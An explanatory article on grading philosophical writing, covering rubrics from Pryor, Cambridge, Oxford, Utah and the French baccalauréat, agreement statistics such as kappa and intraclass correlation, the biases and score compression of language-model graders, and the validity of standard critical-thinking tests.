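# Grading philosophical writing with rubrics and language models

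## Why philosophical writing is hard to grade, and the terms graders use

Grading philosophical writing means judging how well a text argues for its conclusion. Philosophy instructors do this when they mark student essays, often using a rubric, a written list of criteria that usually describes what earns each score. Researchers and AI developers now also use language models to grade students' work and the philosophical writing of other models. Grading is difficult for both people and models because most philosophical questions have no answer key.

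Consider a short argument about abortion:

1. Every fetus is a person.
2. Killing a person is wrong.
3. So killing a fetus is wrong.

Suppose two readers both reject the conclusion. One thinks that an early fetus is not a person. The other grants that it is, but thinks that killing a person is sometimes permissible. They may never agree on which premise is false, but they can agree that the argument is flawed, because the conclusion follows only if "person" means the same thing in both premises, and the writer has not said what it means. If a person is any living human organism, the first premise is easy to accept and the second needs a defense. If a person is a being capable of rational thought and self-awareness, the second premise looks safer, but the first becomes doubtful. In *Guidelines on Writing a Philosophy Paper*, the philosopher Jim Pryor gives students nearly the same three lines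 and calls them "pretty worthless" as they stand, for this reason. A reader who opposes abortion could mark the argument down for the same reason. All of these readers would raise the mark if the writer defined "person" and then defended whichever premise that definition makes doubtful.

This is why instructors usually grade the argument. Pryor tells students that graders do not judge a paper by whether they share its conclusion. He says graders may disagree about which conclusion is right, but "will have no trouble agreeing" on whether the paper argues well for its own. He offers no data for that prediction. Millgram (2024), in *Writing Your Philosophy Paper*, advises students to shape their topic around the argument they come up with, because the argument earns the grade.

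Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) defend the same approach for research in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, for which they collected expert ratings of critiques (texts that argue against a given position). They note that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but that both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important. One of their examples is utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right action is the one with the best total consequences for well-being. Nobody can look up whether it is true, but readers can still assess objections to it. If Alice proposes utilitarianism, Bob might object that it runs into trouble when the amounts of well-being are infinite. His objection is sensible if Alice made a general claim, but nearly irrelevant if she restricted herself to finite cases.

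There is some evidence that people can judge the strength of an argument separately from whether its conclusion is correct. In a test of their own ratings, Cooper and colleagues agreed closely on the strength of a critique even though some of them held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. But they tested this on only one critique, after seven or eight hours of meetings about the set it belonged to, so an instructor grading forty essays alone may not get the same result.

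The separation is also never complete. *Advice for philosophy papers*, a student guide, notes that a logically valid argument from wildly false premises is not very interesting. A grader therefore has to judge how plausible the premises are, and that judgment again depends on the grader's own views. Cooper and colleagues had this problem when a position rested entirely on one contested claim, such as that God exists, and the critique simply denied it. Rating the critique then more or less meant deciding whether the claim was true. They found that this caused much less disagreement than differences over what a text meant, though they add that other raters might have had a different experience.

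Instructors need such grades to mark students' work, and developers need them to evaluate and train models. Models have improved quickly at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and training can reward the correct ones. Philosophical questions have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one. A developer who wants a model to reason well about ethics, or about the risks of AI itself, therefore has to score something else, and argument quality is the natural candidate. Developers may use the score only to measure progress, or they may use it in training as a rubric reward.

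### Rubrics, graders, and what makes a score good

Pryor's rubric has three questions: how well the writer understands the issues, how good the arguments are, and whether the writing is clear and well organized. In holistic scoring, the grader reads the essay with all three in mind and gives one overall mark. In analytic scoring, the grader gives a separate mark for each and combines them by a rule. The choice of rule can change the overall mark considerably. For example, an essay with 80 for understanding, 40 for argument and 80 for clarity gets 67 if the criteria count equally, and 60 if argument counts for half.

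A model grader, or LLM judge, is a language model that scores or compares texts. For example, in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, a study of school essays, Rangel and Davalos (2026) told each model that it was an expert essay rater, gave it the official rubric and one essay, and required a whole-number score from 1 to 6 with a short rationale. In other designs, the model reads two texts and chooses the better one.

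Reliability is the extent to which scores repeat when the same grader rereads a text or a different grader reads it. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended quality. Grading philosophy essays by page count would produce highly reliable scores with little validity, because length is a poor measure of philosophical quality.

Model graders can be consistent and still biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models that compared pairs of general chatbot answers, not philosophy essays. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability above 0.95, but each tended to favor one of the two positions on the page, whichever answer was there. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased grader would have chosen each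 position half the time. The two models departed from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points.

Asking the same model many times does not help with this kind of fault. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring on public collections, found that averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but no more accurate. Adjusting the model's scores against a sample of human-marked essays did help, and 30 to 100 such essays were enough to remove most of the error that this method could remove.

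### Measuring agreement

The usual evidence for a model grader's validity is that its marks match those of competent people. "Match" can mean several things, and a different statistic measures each one.

The most familiar measure of agreement between graders is correlation. The ordinary (Pearson) coefficient is 1 when one grader's marks rise in a perfect straight line with the other's, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman's version applies the same calculation to ranks instead of marks.

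Exact agreement is the share of texts to which both graders give the identical mark. It has an obvious weakness: two graders who pass nearly everyone will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if each grader assigned marks at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe two obstetricians who classify 20 fetal heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), about 0.69.

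On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired answers with human verdicts, Norman and colleagues found that a model grader with the same 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if the two verdicts were equally common. The percentage leaves out pairs that the human called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. An "85% agreement" figure for a model grader is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement chance would produce and which cases the researchers dropped.

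Plain kappa has a drawback for essay marks, because it counts a disagreement between 64 and 65 the same as one between 40 and 65. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily. The common quadratic version takes the average squared gap between the two graders' marks on the same essay, divides it by the average squared gap expected if the marks were paired at random, and subtracts the result from 1. By convention, an automated essay scoring system needs a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.70 before operational use.

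The intraclass correlation is the variance of interest divided by the total variance (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019, *Intraclass correlation*). For essays, it is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the essays rather than from differences between graders or random noise. The "absolute agreement" form counts one grader's constant generosity as an error, while the "consistency" form leaves it out. A consistency value clearly above the absolute agreement value is therefore a sign that somebody is marking systematically high or low.

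Agreement can be very low even among human markers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers of short physics essays had an intraclass correlation of 0.035, and their rank orders correlated at 0.054 on average, which leaves little consensus to compare a model's marks against.

### Four essays, two graders

Suppose an instructor gives four philosophy essays 55, 60, 65 and 70, and a model gives the same essays, in the same order, 65, 66, 67 and 68.

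| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Correlation (Pearson and Spearman) | 1.00 |
| Exact agreement | 0 of 4 |
| Average bias (model minus instructor) | +4 |
| Average size of the gap | 5 |
| Range of marks | 15 for the instructor, 3 for the model |
| Cohen's kappa, plain | −0.07 |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratic weighted | 0.26 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.32 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 0.38 |

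A developer could truthfully advertise that this model's marks correlate perfectly with an expert's, even though the model never gave the right mark. The average bias of +4 marks is also accurate but misleading, because the individual errors are +10, +6, +2 and −2. The model marks the weakest essay far too high and the best one slightly too low, so its marks span only a fifth of the instructor's range.

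A reader could not work this out from any single row of the table. Weighted kappa comes closest to a fair summary, but a very different grader can get nearly the same value. A model that gave 68, 73, 78 and 83, each 13 above the instructor's mark, would have a weighted kappa of 0.27. Subtracting 13 from each of its marks would make them match the instructor's exactly. Subtracting 4 from each of the compressed marks raises their weighted kappa only to 0.38, because they need to be spread further apart. Rangel and Davalos complain that studies in their field often report only one coefficient, which conceals how a model errs.

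Compression can also change the class a student receives. British universities commonly class 70 and above as a first, 60 to 69 as an upper second and 50 to 59 as a lower second. The instructor awarded one first, two upper seconds and one lower second, while the model gave every essay an upper second. The two agree on half the essays, but kappa is 0, as it should be for a grader that puts every essay in the same class.

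Real model graders behave much like the invented one. Rangel and Davalos had 18 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) score 1,000 school essays. Scores of 2, 3 or 4 made up 97% of the models' scores and 85% of the human scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans scored 1. Kimi-K2.6 compressed the scale like the rest, even though its average bias was almost zero (−0.01). The best of the 18 reached a weighted kappa of 0.604. Claude Fable 5.1, a proprietary model, reached 0.748 on the first 50 essays. That is about the level at which human raters agree with each other, but with so few essays the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

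University marking shows the same tendency. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites an earlier comparison on psychology essays in which the machine graded weak essays more leniently than instructors did and strong essays more harshly.

The model's marks in the four-essay example are easy to correct because they keep the essays in order, so a formula can spread them out again. Real scores are harder to correct. Rangel and Davalos used up to 400 human-scored essays to learn where each score level should begin on their best model's output, but its weighted kappa was at most 0.601. Whole-number scores leave few thresholds to adjust, and no rescaling can separate a middling essay from a good one if the model gave both a 3.

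Other statistics can also mislead when used alone. A grader can get a low average error by keeping its marks near the middle. In the physics study, showing the models example essays moved their marks closer to the human average, but their ranking of the essays stayed no better than chance. Cooper and colleagues found that, on their philosophical critiques, only a few leading models of 2025 had a lower squared error than a grader who gave every critique the average score. Correlation doesn't measure whether a grader's scores are too high or too low overall. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, two models that correlated equally well with human scores differed by as much as 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a general comparison of 54 model graders, 36 passed a correlation threshold of 0.80, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa.

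A sensible minimum is to report several of these measures. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) counts a model as well aligned with human raters only if weighted kappa is near 1 and average bias is near 0. It also compares the spread of the model's scores with that of the human scores to detect compression.

Some researchers defend relying on one number. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model gave higher average scores than the experts, with less spread, but it treats rank correlation as the only useful measure of accuracy because funders use the scores to rank proposals. That is reasonable if nobody will use the scores for anything except ranking, which an instructor can rarely promise. Even then, the correlation should be reported alongside the correlation between experts. Individual expert reviewers of those proposals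 correlated with one another at only 0.242 on average, and a model's 0.25 would look like failure to anyone who did not know that.

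## What philosophy instructors grade for and how far they agree

Pryor's prediction that graders will agree on how well a paper argues is plausible only if they look for roughly the same things. They largely do, since instructors nearly everywhere want reasons, relevance and an organized discussion. But their published guidance conflicts on other points, so two instructors could each follow their own department's criteria and still grade the same essay differently.

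### What the guidance asks for

The University of Utah's *Writing and Analysis in Philosophy Courses* is a short rubric with separate grades for writing and analysis. The University of Cambridge's *Guidelines for Examiners and Assessors for Philosophy Tripos Examinations 2025* (2025) describe the work that earns each band of marks in the Tripos, the university's undergraduate examinations. In France, philosophy is a compulsory four-hour paper in the baccalauréat, the national examination at the end of secondary school. Candidates write either a commentary on a text or a dissertation, an essay on a set question. The rules are in *Épreuve terminale de philosophie* (2024), published by Éduscol, the education ministry's website for teachers. Éduscol also lists what markers should value in a dissertation.

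| | Pryor | University of Utah | University of Cambridge | Éduscol (dissertation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | One small claim, stated clearly | Stated at the outset; supporting it is the main measure of success | No thesis required by name; close focus on the question's wording | The question turned into a philosophical problem |
| Exposition | Exact, charitable, and only what the argument needs | Claims broken into their component concepts | Accuracy, detail, breadth of reference | Analysis of concepts and examples; philosophical knowledge that serves the question |
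| Argument | Starts from assumptions opponents could accept | Makes the case for the thesis | Coherent; more sophisticated in first-class work | Coherent, and develops in stages |
| Objections | Raise the strongest and answer them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Reflection that enters into dialogue with itself |
| Clarity | Plain words, obvious structure | Orderly, free of errors | Organization; greater clarity can help earn a first | Unintelligible or unstructured scripts get 5 out of 20 at most |
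| Independent thought | The student's own argument, or own development of one | Not mentioned | One way to reach 80 or more | Not listed |

Instructors disagree most sharply about breadth. Pryor tells students to make a modest point and cut everything that does not bear on it. Cambridge requires first-class work to discuss a wider range of relevant material than upper-second work. If a student spends a whole essay developing one good counterexample to the view that personal identity consists in memory, Pryor might be delighted, but a Cambridge examiner could reasonably give it only an upper second.

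French markers also assess whether candidates can identify, pose and formulate a problem, according to Éduscol's *Note de service relative aux modalités d'évaluation des candidats*, which covers the technological version of the baccalauréat. A Utah student who announces a thesis in the first paragraph is doing what the department wants, but a French marker might think the student had skipped the step of showing why the question is hard. Pryor falls somewhere between the two, since he wants a clear main claim but accepts papers that end undecided if they give reasons for the indecision.

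Instructors also differ on how much originality a top grade requires. In *Guidelines on Grades*, Pryor describes an A paper as clear, well argued and original, and denies an A to a clear paper that gives only the obvious response. Under the University of Oxford's *Part C Mathematics and Philosophy Exam Conventions 2025-26*, examiners can give a first for a thorough and well-argued answer. The descriptions include "independent" argument at marks of 78 and 81, and originality only at 84 and above. Utah's description of an A doesn't include originality. A thorough, clear but unoriginal essay could therefore get an A at Utah and a first at Oxford, but at best an A- from Pryor.

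Instructors also disagree about whether clarity is separate from good argument. The Utah rubric bases part of the writing grade on whether readers can tell how the arguments are supposed to go, "whether or not they are good arguments". Pryor holds that clear writing and organization cannot be separated from good philosophical thinking. If clarity and argument are scored separately, a Utah instructor should give a perfectly clear but bad argument a high score for clarity and a low one for argument, while an instructor who agrees with Pryor may not regard the two scores as independent.

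Markers may also differ in how generously they read. Pryor advises students to write for a reader who is "lazy, stupid, and mean" and who will pick the less plausible meaning of anything ambiguous. The Académie de La Réunion, a French regional education authority, tells markers to be benevolent and to see what is in the script. Pryor is describing an imaginary reader and may grade more kindly himself, but a marker who read that way would give lower marks to essays with good ideas that are badly expressed.

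### What the descriptors leave open

Even markers who use the same criteria have to interpret them. For 70 to 74, the lowest band of first-class marks, Cambridge requires all the merits of a good upper second, a wider range of material, and a higher "level of precision or clarity or sophistication of argument". Two markers could check the range of material by listing the positions each essay discusses, but they could not check sophistication that way. One might see it in an essay that draws four careful distinctions, and the other in an essay that reaches the same result with one. The criterion also says "or", so an essay with a fairly simple argument could apparently qualify through exceptional clarity. The markers also need to agree on what a good upper second is before they can tell what goes beyond it.

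The descriptors for weaker work have the same problem. Cambridge's descriptors for 40–44 and 45–49 differ by one word, with "extensive" serious deficiencies in the lower band and "some" in the higher. Utah defines a B as a good performance relative to the A-level goals, a C as a standard one and a D as a substandard one. Students could learn a lot from Utah's description of an A, but these definitions give graders almost no help in deciding between a B and a C.

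Grade descriptions also don't settle how strict to be. Pryor reports that fewer than 10% of students write above B- level in their first attempts at philosophy. Another instructor could use his descriptions word for word and give half the class a B+. Cambridge tells examiners not to be "grudging with first-class marks". It also warns that averaging squeezes final marks into a narrow band, and asks examiners to use the full range on individual answers. Oxford tries to widen the range by having markers give initial first-class marks only in multiples of three. Both universities recognize that human markers compress the scale too. If a researcher compares a model's marks with Oxford's initial marks, a 74 from the model can never match exactly.

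French officials acknowledge that written guidance can settle little. The *Éléments d'évaluation* (2025), notes for markers on a set of baccalauréat questions, state that they cannot be converted directly into a marking scale. They are meant to give teachers common ground for the meetings where they harmonize their marking, and the teachers add points from the scripts that the notes did not anticipate. The Académie de La Réunion attributes consistent marking to a professional culture that teachers maintain through training and annual marking sessions.

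### How far markers agree

British philosophy examinations should be a good source of data on how far markers agree. At Oxford, two markers independently mark every philosophy script in the final examinations. They then discuss any difference and try to agree on a mark, and a third marker steps in if they can't. Cambridge does much the same after the first year, but examiners discuss a script only if the gap between their marks is large or could affect the student's class. Otherwise they average the two marks.

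As a rule of thumb, Cambridge calls a gap between two examiners' marks "small" if it is less than 10 marks, "large" if it is 10 to 14, and "very large" if it is 15 or more. If one examiner gave a script 60 and the other gave it 69, the faculty would count that as a small disagreement, even though most classes are only ten marks wide. The chair of examiners sets these thresholds in light of how common disagreements are, so gaps of several marks are presumably routine, though the thresholds don't measure how often examiners disagree.

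Few published figures show how far examiners agree on whole philosophy essays. Faculties that double-mark could help a great deal by releasing the marks each examiner gave before any discussion, since an agreed mark doesn't show how far the examiners differed. Cambridge keeps examiners' separate marks for one month after publishing the class lists, then destroys them or anonymizes them for statistical use.

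Averaging reduces this noise in a student's overall mark. Suppose that each marker's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 5 marks. Two markers would then differ by 10 or more on about 16% of scripts. But a second- or third-year Cambridge student's overall mark is usually an average over five papers with two markers each, so its error would have a standard deviation of only about 1.6. The error would be larger if markers share the same prejudices, because averaging does not remove those. An instructor who grades one essay alone has no other marks to average, and neither does a researcher who compares a model with that instructor.

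At a French workshop described in the Académie de Besançon's *Bilan atelier 4*, four philosophy teachers independently marked four scripts from the 2023 baccalauréat on whether knowledge harms sensibility. This was a two-hour essay from a paper that combined literature and philosophy, so the teachers expected less than they would of a four-hour dissertation. Literature teachers marked the other half of each script, and the two groups then compared their combined totals with the original examination marks.

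| Script | Philosophy marks before agreement (out of 10) | Agreed philosophy mark | Workshop total (out of 20) | Original total (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 7 | 6.5 | 14 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 to 8 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 to 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The four philosophy teachers agreed well with each other. All ranked script 3 third and script 4 last, and three ranked script 2 first. Their rankings have an average Spearman correlation of 0.9, though a high figure is easy to get with four scripts when two are plainly weaker than the rest.

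The workshop teachers agreed much less with the original marking. Script 2 had received 8 out of 20, below script 3, and the workshop raised it to 14. The totals include literature, so the philosophy essay does not account for the whole six-point gap, but the original comments on it were unfavorable too. The original markers had noticed that the candidate knew a lot, but marked the script down because the candidate had connected this knowledge poorly, or not at all, to the question. The workshop teachers also saw flaws, but they gave more credit for the essay's many references and its effort to approach the subject from several angles.

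Éduscol's criteria for the dissertation might not have settled this disagreement. Under these criteria, markers should value philosophical knowledge that serves the question, so one side could have cited the knowledge and the other its relevance to the question. The workshop teachers blamed a bias in the original marking, suggesting that markers look for points to award in a poor script but let clumsy passages lower the mark of a fairly good one. That may be right, but four scripts are too few to establish it, and the teachers may have been too generous to script 2. After discussing it, they settled on 8 out of 10, the highest mark any of them had given.

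The gaps can be larger elsewhere in British universities. In one exercise, several experienced examiners marked the same six undergraduate scripts. One examiner gave an essay 85, an excellent first, and another gave it 50, on the border between a second and a third. Experienced examiners can therefore differ by 35 marks, though this was the most extreme case and is a poor guide to the typical gap.

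One likely reason is that markers often do not work from the written criteria. In *Mark my words*, a study of university marking in general rather than philosophy, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) had 12 lecturers from two universities think aloud while each graded two assignments. The lecturers judged the work as a whole. Many did not use the written criteria, and those who did mostly used them to refine, check or justify a mark they had already reached. If philosophers mark the same way, giving a model the department's rubric does not give it the standard that produced the department's marks.

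Such disagreement may not always be error. The *Review of double marking research* (2014) points out that combining two independent marks means accepting that examiners can legitimately differ and that a student may not have one true score. On script 2, an examiner who thinks philosophy is mainly about answering the question and one who thinks it is also about knowing the tradition could both be marking competently. Averaging their marks is a reasonable compromise, but it may produce a mark that neither would defend.

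### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

Royce Sadler, an Australian education researcher, argued in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009) that better rubrics would not remove this problem. Any rubric lists only a few of the many qualities that might matter, and a grader sometimes discovers only while reading that an unlisted one is decisive for a particular piece. A philosophy essay, for example, might be accurate, organized and well supported, yet use examples that tacitly assume its conclusion. Few instructors would think to list that fault in advance, and a longer list would still miss others.

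Sadler also thought that the listed criteria overlap and need interpretation, as with clarity and argument in the Utah rubric. Adding definitions doesn't solve this, because they contain words like "relevant" and "thorough" that also need interpreting. A grader can also find an essay brilliant overall and then see that its separate scores add up to a merely good mark. The grader must either accept a mark that seems wrong or change the separate scores. The lecturers Bloxham and colleagues described, who used criteria to justify marks they had already reached, closely resemble graders who change the scores.

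None of this makes grading arbitrary, and Sadler did not think it was. He believed that experienced academics can recognize quality and explain their judgments afterwards, and he wanted them to calibrate their standards by marking the same pieces and defending their marks to each other. The usual reply to his argument is therefore similar to what he proposed. *The complexity of grading student work* (2023) argues that graders need to identify their unwritten criteria and share them with colleagues to reduce variation in grades. A rubric can still help by giving graders specific criteria to debate.

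For Cambridge's first-year papers, the first marker picks out the best and worst unproblematic scripts and the ones closest to 70, 65, 60, 55 and 50, and a second examiner reads them to check whether the first marker's standards are right. This is a sensible way to connect words like "sophistication" to actual essays, but it is a weak test of agreement because the second examiner already knows the scripts' marks.

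It is less clear how much discussion helps. *Let's Stop the Pretence of Consistent Marking* (2016), a study of 24 experienced British assessors in four subjects including history, found that they differed in which criteria they chose and how they ranked and applied them. It concluded that sharing standards may bring assessors closer, but that some variation is inevitable in judgments this complex. Agreement at the end of a meeting is poor evidence either way, since markers can defer to a senior or stubborn colleague. A better test would be to have them score essays independently before the discussion and new ones after it, then compare the gaps between their marks.

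## Standard critical-thinking rubrics and tests

Education researchers and testing companies have produced many instruments for measuring critical thinking. These reward much of what philosophers look for, such as noticing assumptions and taking opposing views seriously, but none of the five below looks like a good replacement for an instructor's own philosophy rubric. Three are tests with their own tasks, so an instructor can't use them to grade an essay on free will. The other two are rubrics that fit almost any essay, but less evidence supports them, and they blur some distinctions that matter in philosophy. The tests are more useful for finding out whether a course has improved students' reasoning.

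### What graders and test-takers do

On the Ennis–Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test, students read a complex argument and write another in response (Teach For All, *The Ennis-Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test*). The argument is a letter to a newspaper in the fictional town of Moorburg, and its writer wants to ban overnight street parking. Students write a paragraph assessing each of the letter's eight paragraphs, then a ninth assessing the letter as a whole. In one paragraph, the letter writer relies on a police chief's traffic study, and a good answer mentions other possible explanations for its results. The grader can give up to 3 points for each of the first eight answers and up to 5 for the last, or take off a point for a bad answer, so totals range from −9 to 29.

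The Collegiate Learning Assessment (CLA+) has a 60-minute written task and 30 minutes of multiple-choice questions. In the written task, students recommend a solution to a realistic problem using a folder of documents, which may include reports, data tables and emails. Its publisher, the Council for Aid to Education (2025), says the folder contains all the information students need. Scorers give each answer separate marks from 1 to 6 for analysis and problem solving, writing effectiveness, and writing mechanics.

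The California Critical Thinking Skills Test (CCTST) is a 45-minute multiple-choice test, so it needs no grader. Its publisher reports an overall score and separate scores for skills such as analysis, inference and evaluation.

The two rubrics apply to work that students wrote for another purpose. The *Holistic Critical Thinking Scoring Rubric* (Facione and Facione, 1994) has four levels, and the rater picks one for the whole piece. At the top level, students consistently do nearly everything on a short list, which includes identifying the most important arguments on both sides. At the bottom level, they hastily dismiss strong counter-arguments and show "hostility to reason".

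The VALUE rubric for critical thinking, from the Association of American Colleges and Universities (AAC&U), is analytic. Raters give separate scores of up to 4 for the explanation of the issue, the use of evidence, the treatment of context and assumptions, the student's own position, and the conclusions. Colleges mostly use the rubric to evaluate their teaching. For example, the University of Texas at Arlington's *Critical Thinking Report Spring 2025* (2025) covers student papers from anthropology and trigonometry courses.

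### How well raters agree

Graders of the Ennis–Weir essay test usually agree closely. Ennis, who co-wrote the test, collected results from 24 studies of it in *Supplement to the Test/Manual Entitled the Ennis-Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test* (2005). In seven groups of 25 to 101 college scripts, agreement between raters ranged from 0.72 to 0.99, with a median of about 0.9. This is high for an essay test, but every student responds to the same letter, and graders know in advance what is wrong with each paragraph. Instructors marking essays on different questions don't have that advantage and shouldn't expect the same agreement.

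Raters using the VALUE rubric agree less. AAC&U's *On Solid Ground* (2017) reports inter-rater reliabilities of 0.64 to 0.70 for critical thinking and calls such figures moderate to strong. AAC&U also argues, fairly, that the question should be whether scorers can agree, not whether the rubric itself is reliable. Agreement depends on the raters and the essays as well as the rubric, so the published figures are weak evidence of how well different raters at another college would agree. Szafran's *Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability*, a case study of AAC&U rubrics in use, found that the reported agreement was wrong and the corrected figure was inadequate. He warns against ending rater training before practice scores show satisfactory agreement.

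The guidance for the holistic rubric also relies on local training. According to Temple University's *Holistic Critical Thinking Scoring Rubric*, two raters usually score each piece, and they should settle disagreements by discussion or with a third rater. The guidance strongly discourages averaging their scores, whereas Cambridge averages marks when the gap between examiners is small. It also rules out half points. The rubric has only four levels, so two raters who are one level apart may disagree about whether the work is acceptable.

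Some disagreements between raters come from the rubric's wording. Suppose a student criticizes Kant for thinking that lying is fine whenever it has good results, which is roughly the opposite of his view. Cal Poly's version of the holistic rubric instructs raters to score only the reasoning and ignore content knowledge, so one rater might disregard the mistake. Another might lower the score because Facione and Facione list accurate interpretation of statements among the marks of strong work. A philosophy instructor would almost certainly consider the mistake a serious fault.

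The VALUE rubric has a similar problem. In the version on PhysPort, a website for physics teachers, the second-lowest level for conclusions describes a conclusion that follows from the information "because information is chosen to fit the desired conclusion". Philosophers who defend a thesis normally choose premises that support it, so a rater could fault nearly every philosophy essay for this, or only those that ignore contrary considerations. The second reading is better, but the wording was probably meant for students who cherry-pick facts, and a department would have to write its own guidance for arguments that use few facts.

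### What the scores measure

Good agreement doesn't show that the scores measure critical thinking. One way to check is to compare them with scores on other tests.

| Test | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ennis–Weir | Verbal section of the SAT, a US college admission test (155 college students) | 0.40 |
| Ennis–Weir | College grades (171 students) | 0.28 |
| Ennis–Weir | Watson–Glaser, a multiple-choice critical-thinking test (187 college students) | 0.37 |
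| Ennis–Weir | Watson–Glaser (172 high-school students) | 0.28 |
| CLA+ written task | CLA+ multiple-choice section | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| CCTST | SAT (business students) | about 0.75 |
| CCTST | CAT, another critical-thinking test | 0.65 |

CCTST scores correlate strongly with general academic ability. Bycio and Allen, in *The California Critical Thinking Skills Test And Business School Performance*, found that SAT scores alone predicted 56% of the variance in CCTST scores. The CCTST was not especially closely related to the parts of the degree that seem to need critical thinking most, such as the capstone course, though they had expected it to be. The best evidence for the CCTST is probably its correlation with the CAT. Tennessee Tech's *CAT Technical Information* reports a correlation of only 0.52 between the CAT and the SAT, so the two critical-thinking tests may both measure something that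 the SAT doesn't.

Ennis–Weir scores depend much less on whatever the SAT measures. Their correlation with SAT Verbal scores is 0.40, so SAT Verbal accounts for only 16% of the variance. But they correlate no more strongly with the Watson–Glaser, even though both tests claim to measure critical thinking. Ennis replies that the tests rest on different conceptions of critical thinking, that only the Ennis–Weir makes students construct their own answers, and that the Watson–Glaser has long-standing flaws. He may be right. Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing Critical Thinking in Higher Education*, also found that definitions of critical thinking overlap but differ greatly in their core features. If so, an instructor has to decide which conception suits philosophy before choosing a test, because tests labelled "critical thinking" may measure different things.

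The correlation of 0.40 to 0.50 between the two halves of the CLA+ is harder to explain this way, since the publisher designed both to measure the same skills. Allowing for the measurement error that the publisher reports would raise it to only about 0.5 to 0.6. The three marks for the written task correlate so closely that their internal consistency is 0.92. The Council for Aid to Education presents this as high reliability, but one mark is for grammar and vocabulary and another is for analysis, so the figure may also mean that fluent writing raises an answer's marks on every criterion. The scoring criteria explicitly reward elaboration and complex vocabulary, and both could favor longer essays.

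Scores also depend on how hard students try, and students often have little to gain from doing well. CLA+ students rate their effort on the written task at 3.68 out of 5 on average, and the publisher concludes that they take it seriously. That is a generous reading of a self-report, and many students could have barely tried even with that average. The problem is worst when a college tests students before and after a course, because a change in motivation can look like a change in skill.

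Scores can also depend on the instructions. In an experiment that Ennis describes, 64 high-school students took one of three versions of his test. The average was 8.8 on the standard version, 9.4 with general hints at the start, such as to think of alternatives, and 14.5 with a specific hint after each paragraph of the letter. Ennis reasonably counts this in the test's favor, because critical thinkers should look for alternatives without prompting. But the specific hints raised the average by nearly six points, so differences between classes may reflect their instructions. By comparison, 977 first-year students in another study gained only 5.3 points from a year-long course in critical thinking and writing. An instructor who tells students to answer the strongest objection to their thesis is giving them a similar hint.

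The most important objection for grading philosophy is that skill on these tasks may not transfer to it. John McPeck, a philosopher of education, argued that there is no general skill of critical thinking, because thinking is always about some subject and each subject has its own standards for good reasons. Even if McPeck goes too far, a student who can criticize a parking proposal may not be able to criticize an argument about personal identity. Multiple-choice tests have another problem. *Critical Thinking about Critical Thinking Tests* notes that their questions need limited background material and wording that has only one interpretation, but finding different interpretations is a large part of philosophy. For example, a test-writer who wanted to use Pryor's abortion argument would first have to remove the ambiguity in "person".

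Ennis's general reply to doubts about validity is that no test is valid in every situation. He asks whether a test measures what it should in standard conditions, and accepts that it may fail elsewhere, for example with students who are not native English speakers. By that standard, the Ennis–Weir could test everyday argument well and still measure philosophical ability poorly.

### Whether studying philosophy raises the scores

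If the tests measure something close to philosophical skill, philosophy courses should raise scores, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In one study that Ennis lists, 21 gifted high-school students gained 3.9 points on the Ennis–Weir during an introductory philosophy course, while 39 in an English course gained 2.2. The students did not choose the test or the grader, but the groups were small and started at different levels, and the study gave no standard deviations.

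Forty-four college students who took a standard deductive logic course in their first year scored 11.2 at the start and 9.5 as seniors, while a comparison group of 387 students who had taken the critical thinking and writing course rose from 7.9 to 16.0. This doesn't surprise Ennis, who thinks that symbolic logic courses teach little that helps with ordinary arguments. He gives a similar explanation for 148 high-school students whose scores fell after lessons in persuasive writing, saying that persuasion aims to win people over rather than to get things right, as critical thinking does. A test that doesn't reward mere persuasiveness would be very useful. But Ennis treats gains as evidence that the test works and explains missing gains by saying that the course didn't teach critical thinking, so it is hard to see what result he would accept as evidence against the test.

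*Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?* (Álvarez Ortiz, 2007) pooled the available studies to compare different kinds of course. Philosophy students improved, apparently more than university students in general, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Critical thinking courses produced larger gains than ordinary philosophy courses, and those built around argument mapping produced larger gains still. In argument mapping, students diagram an argument, with a box for each claim and lines showing which claims support which.

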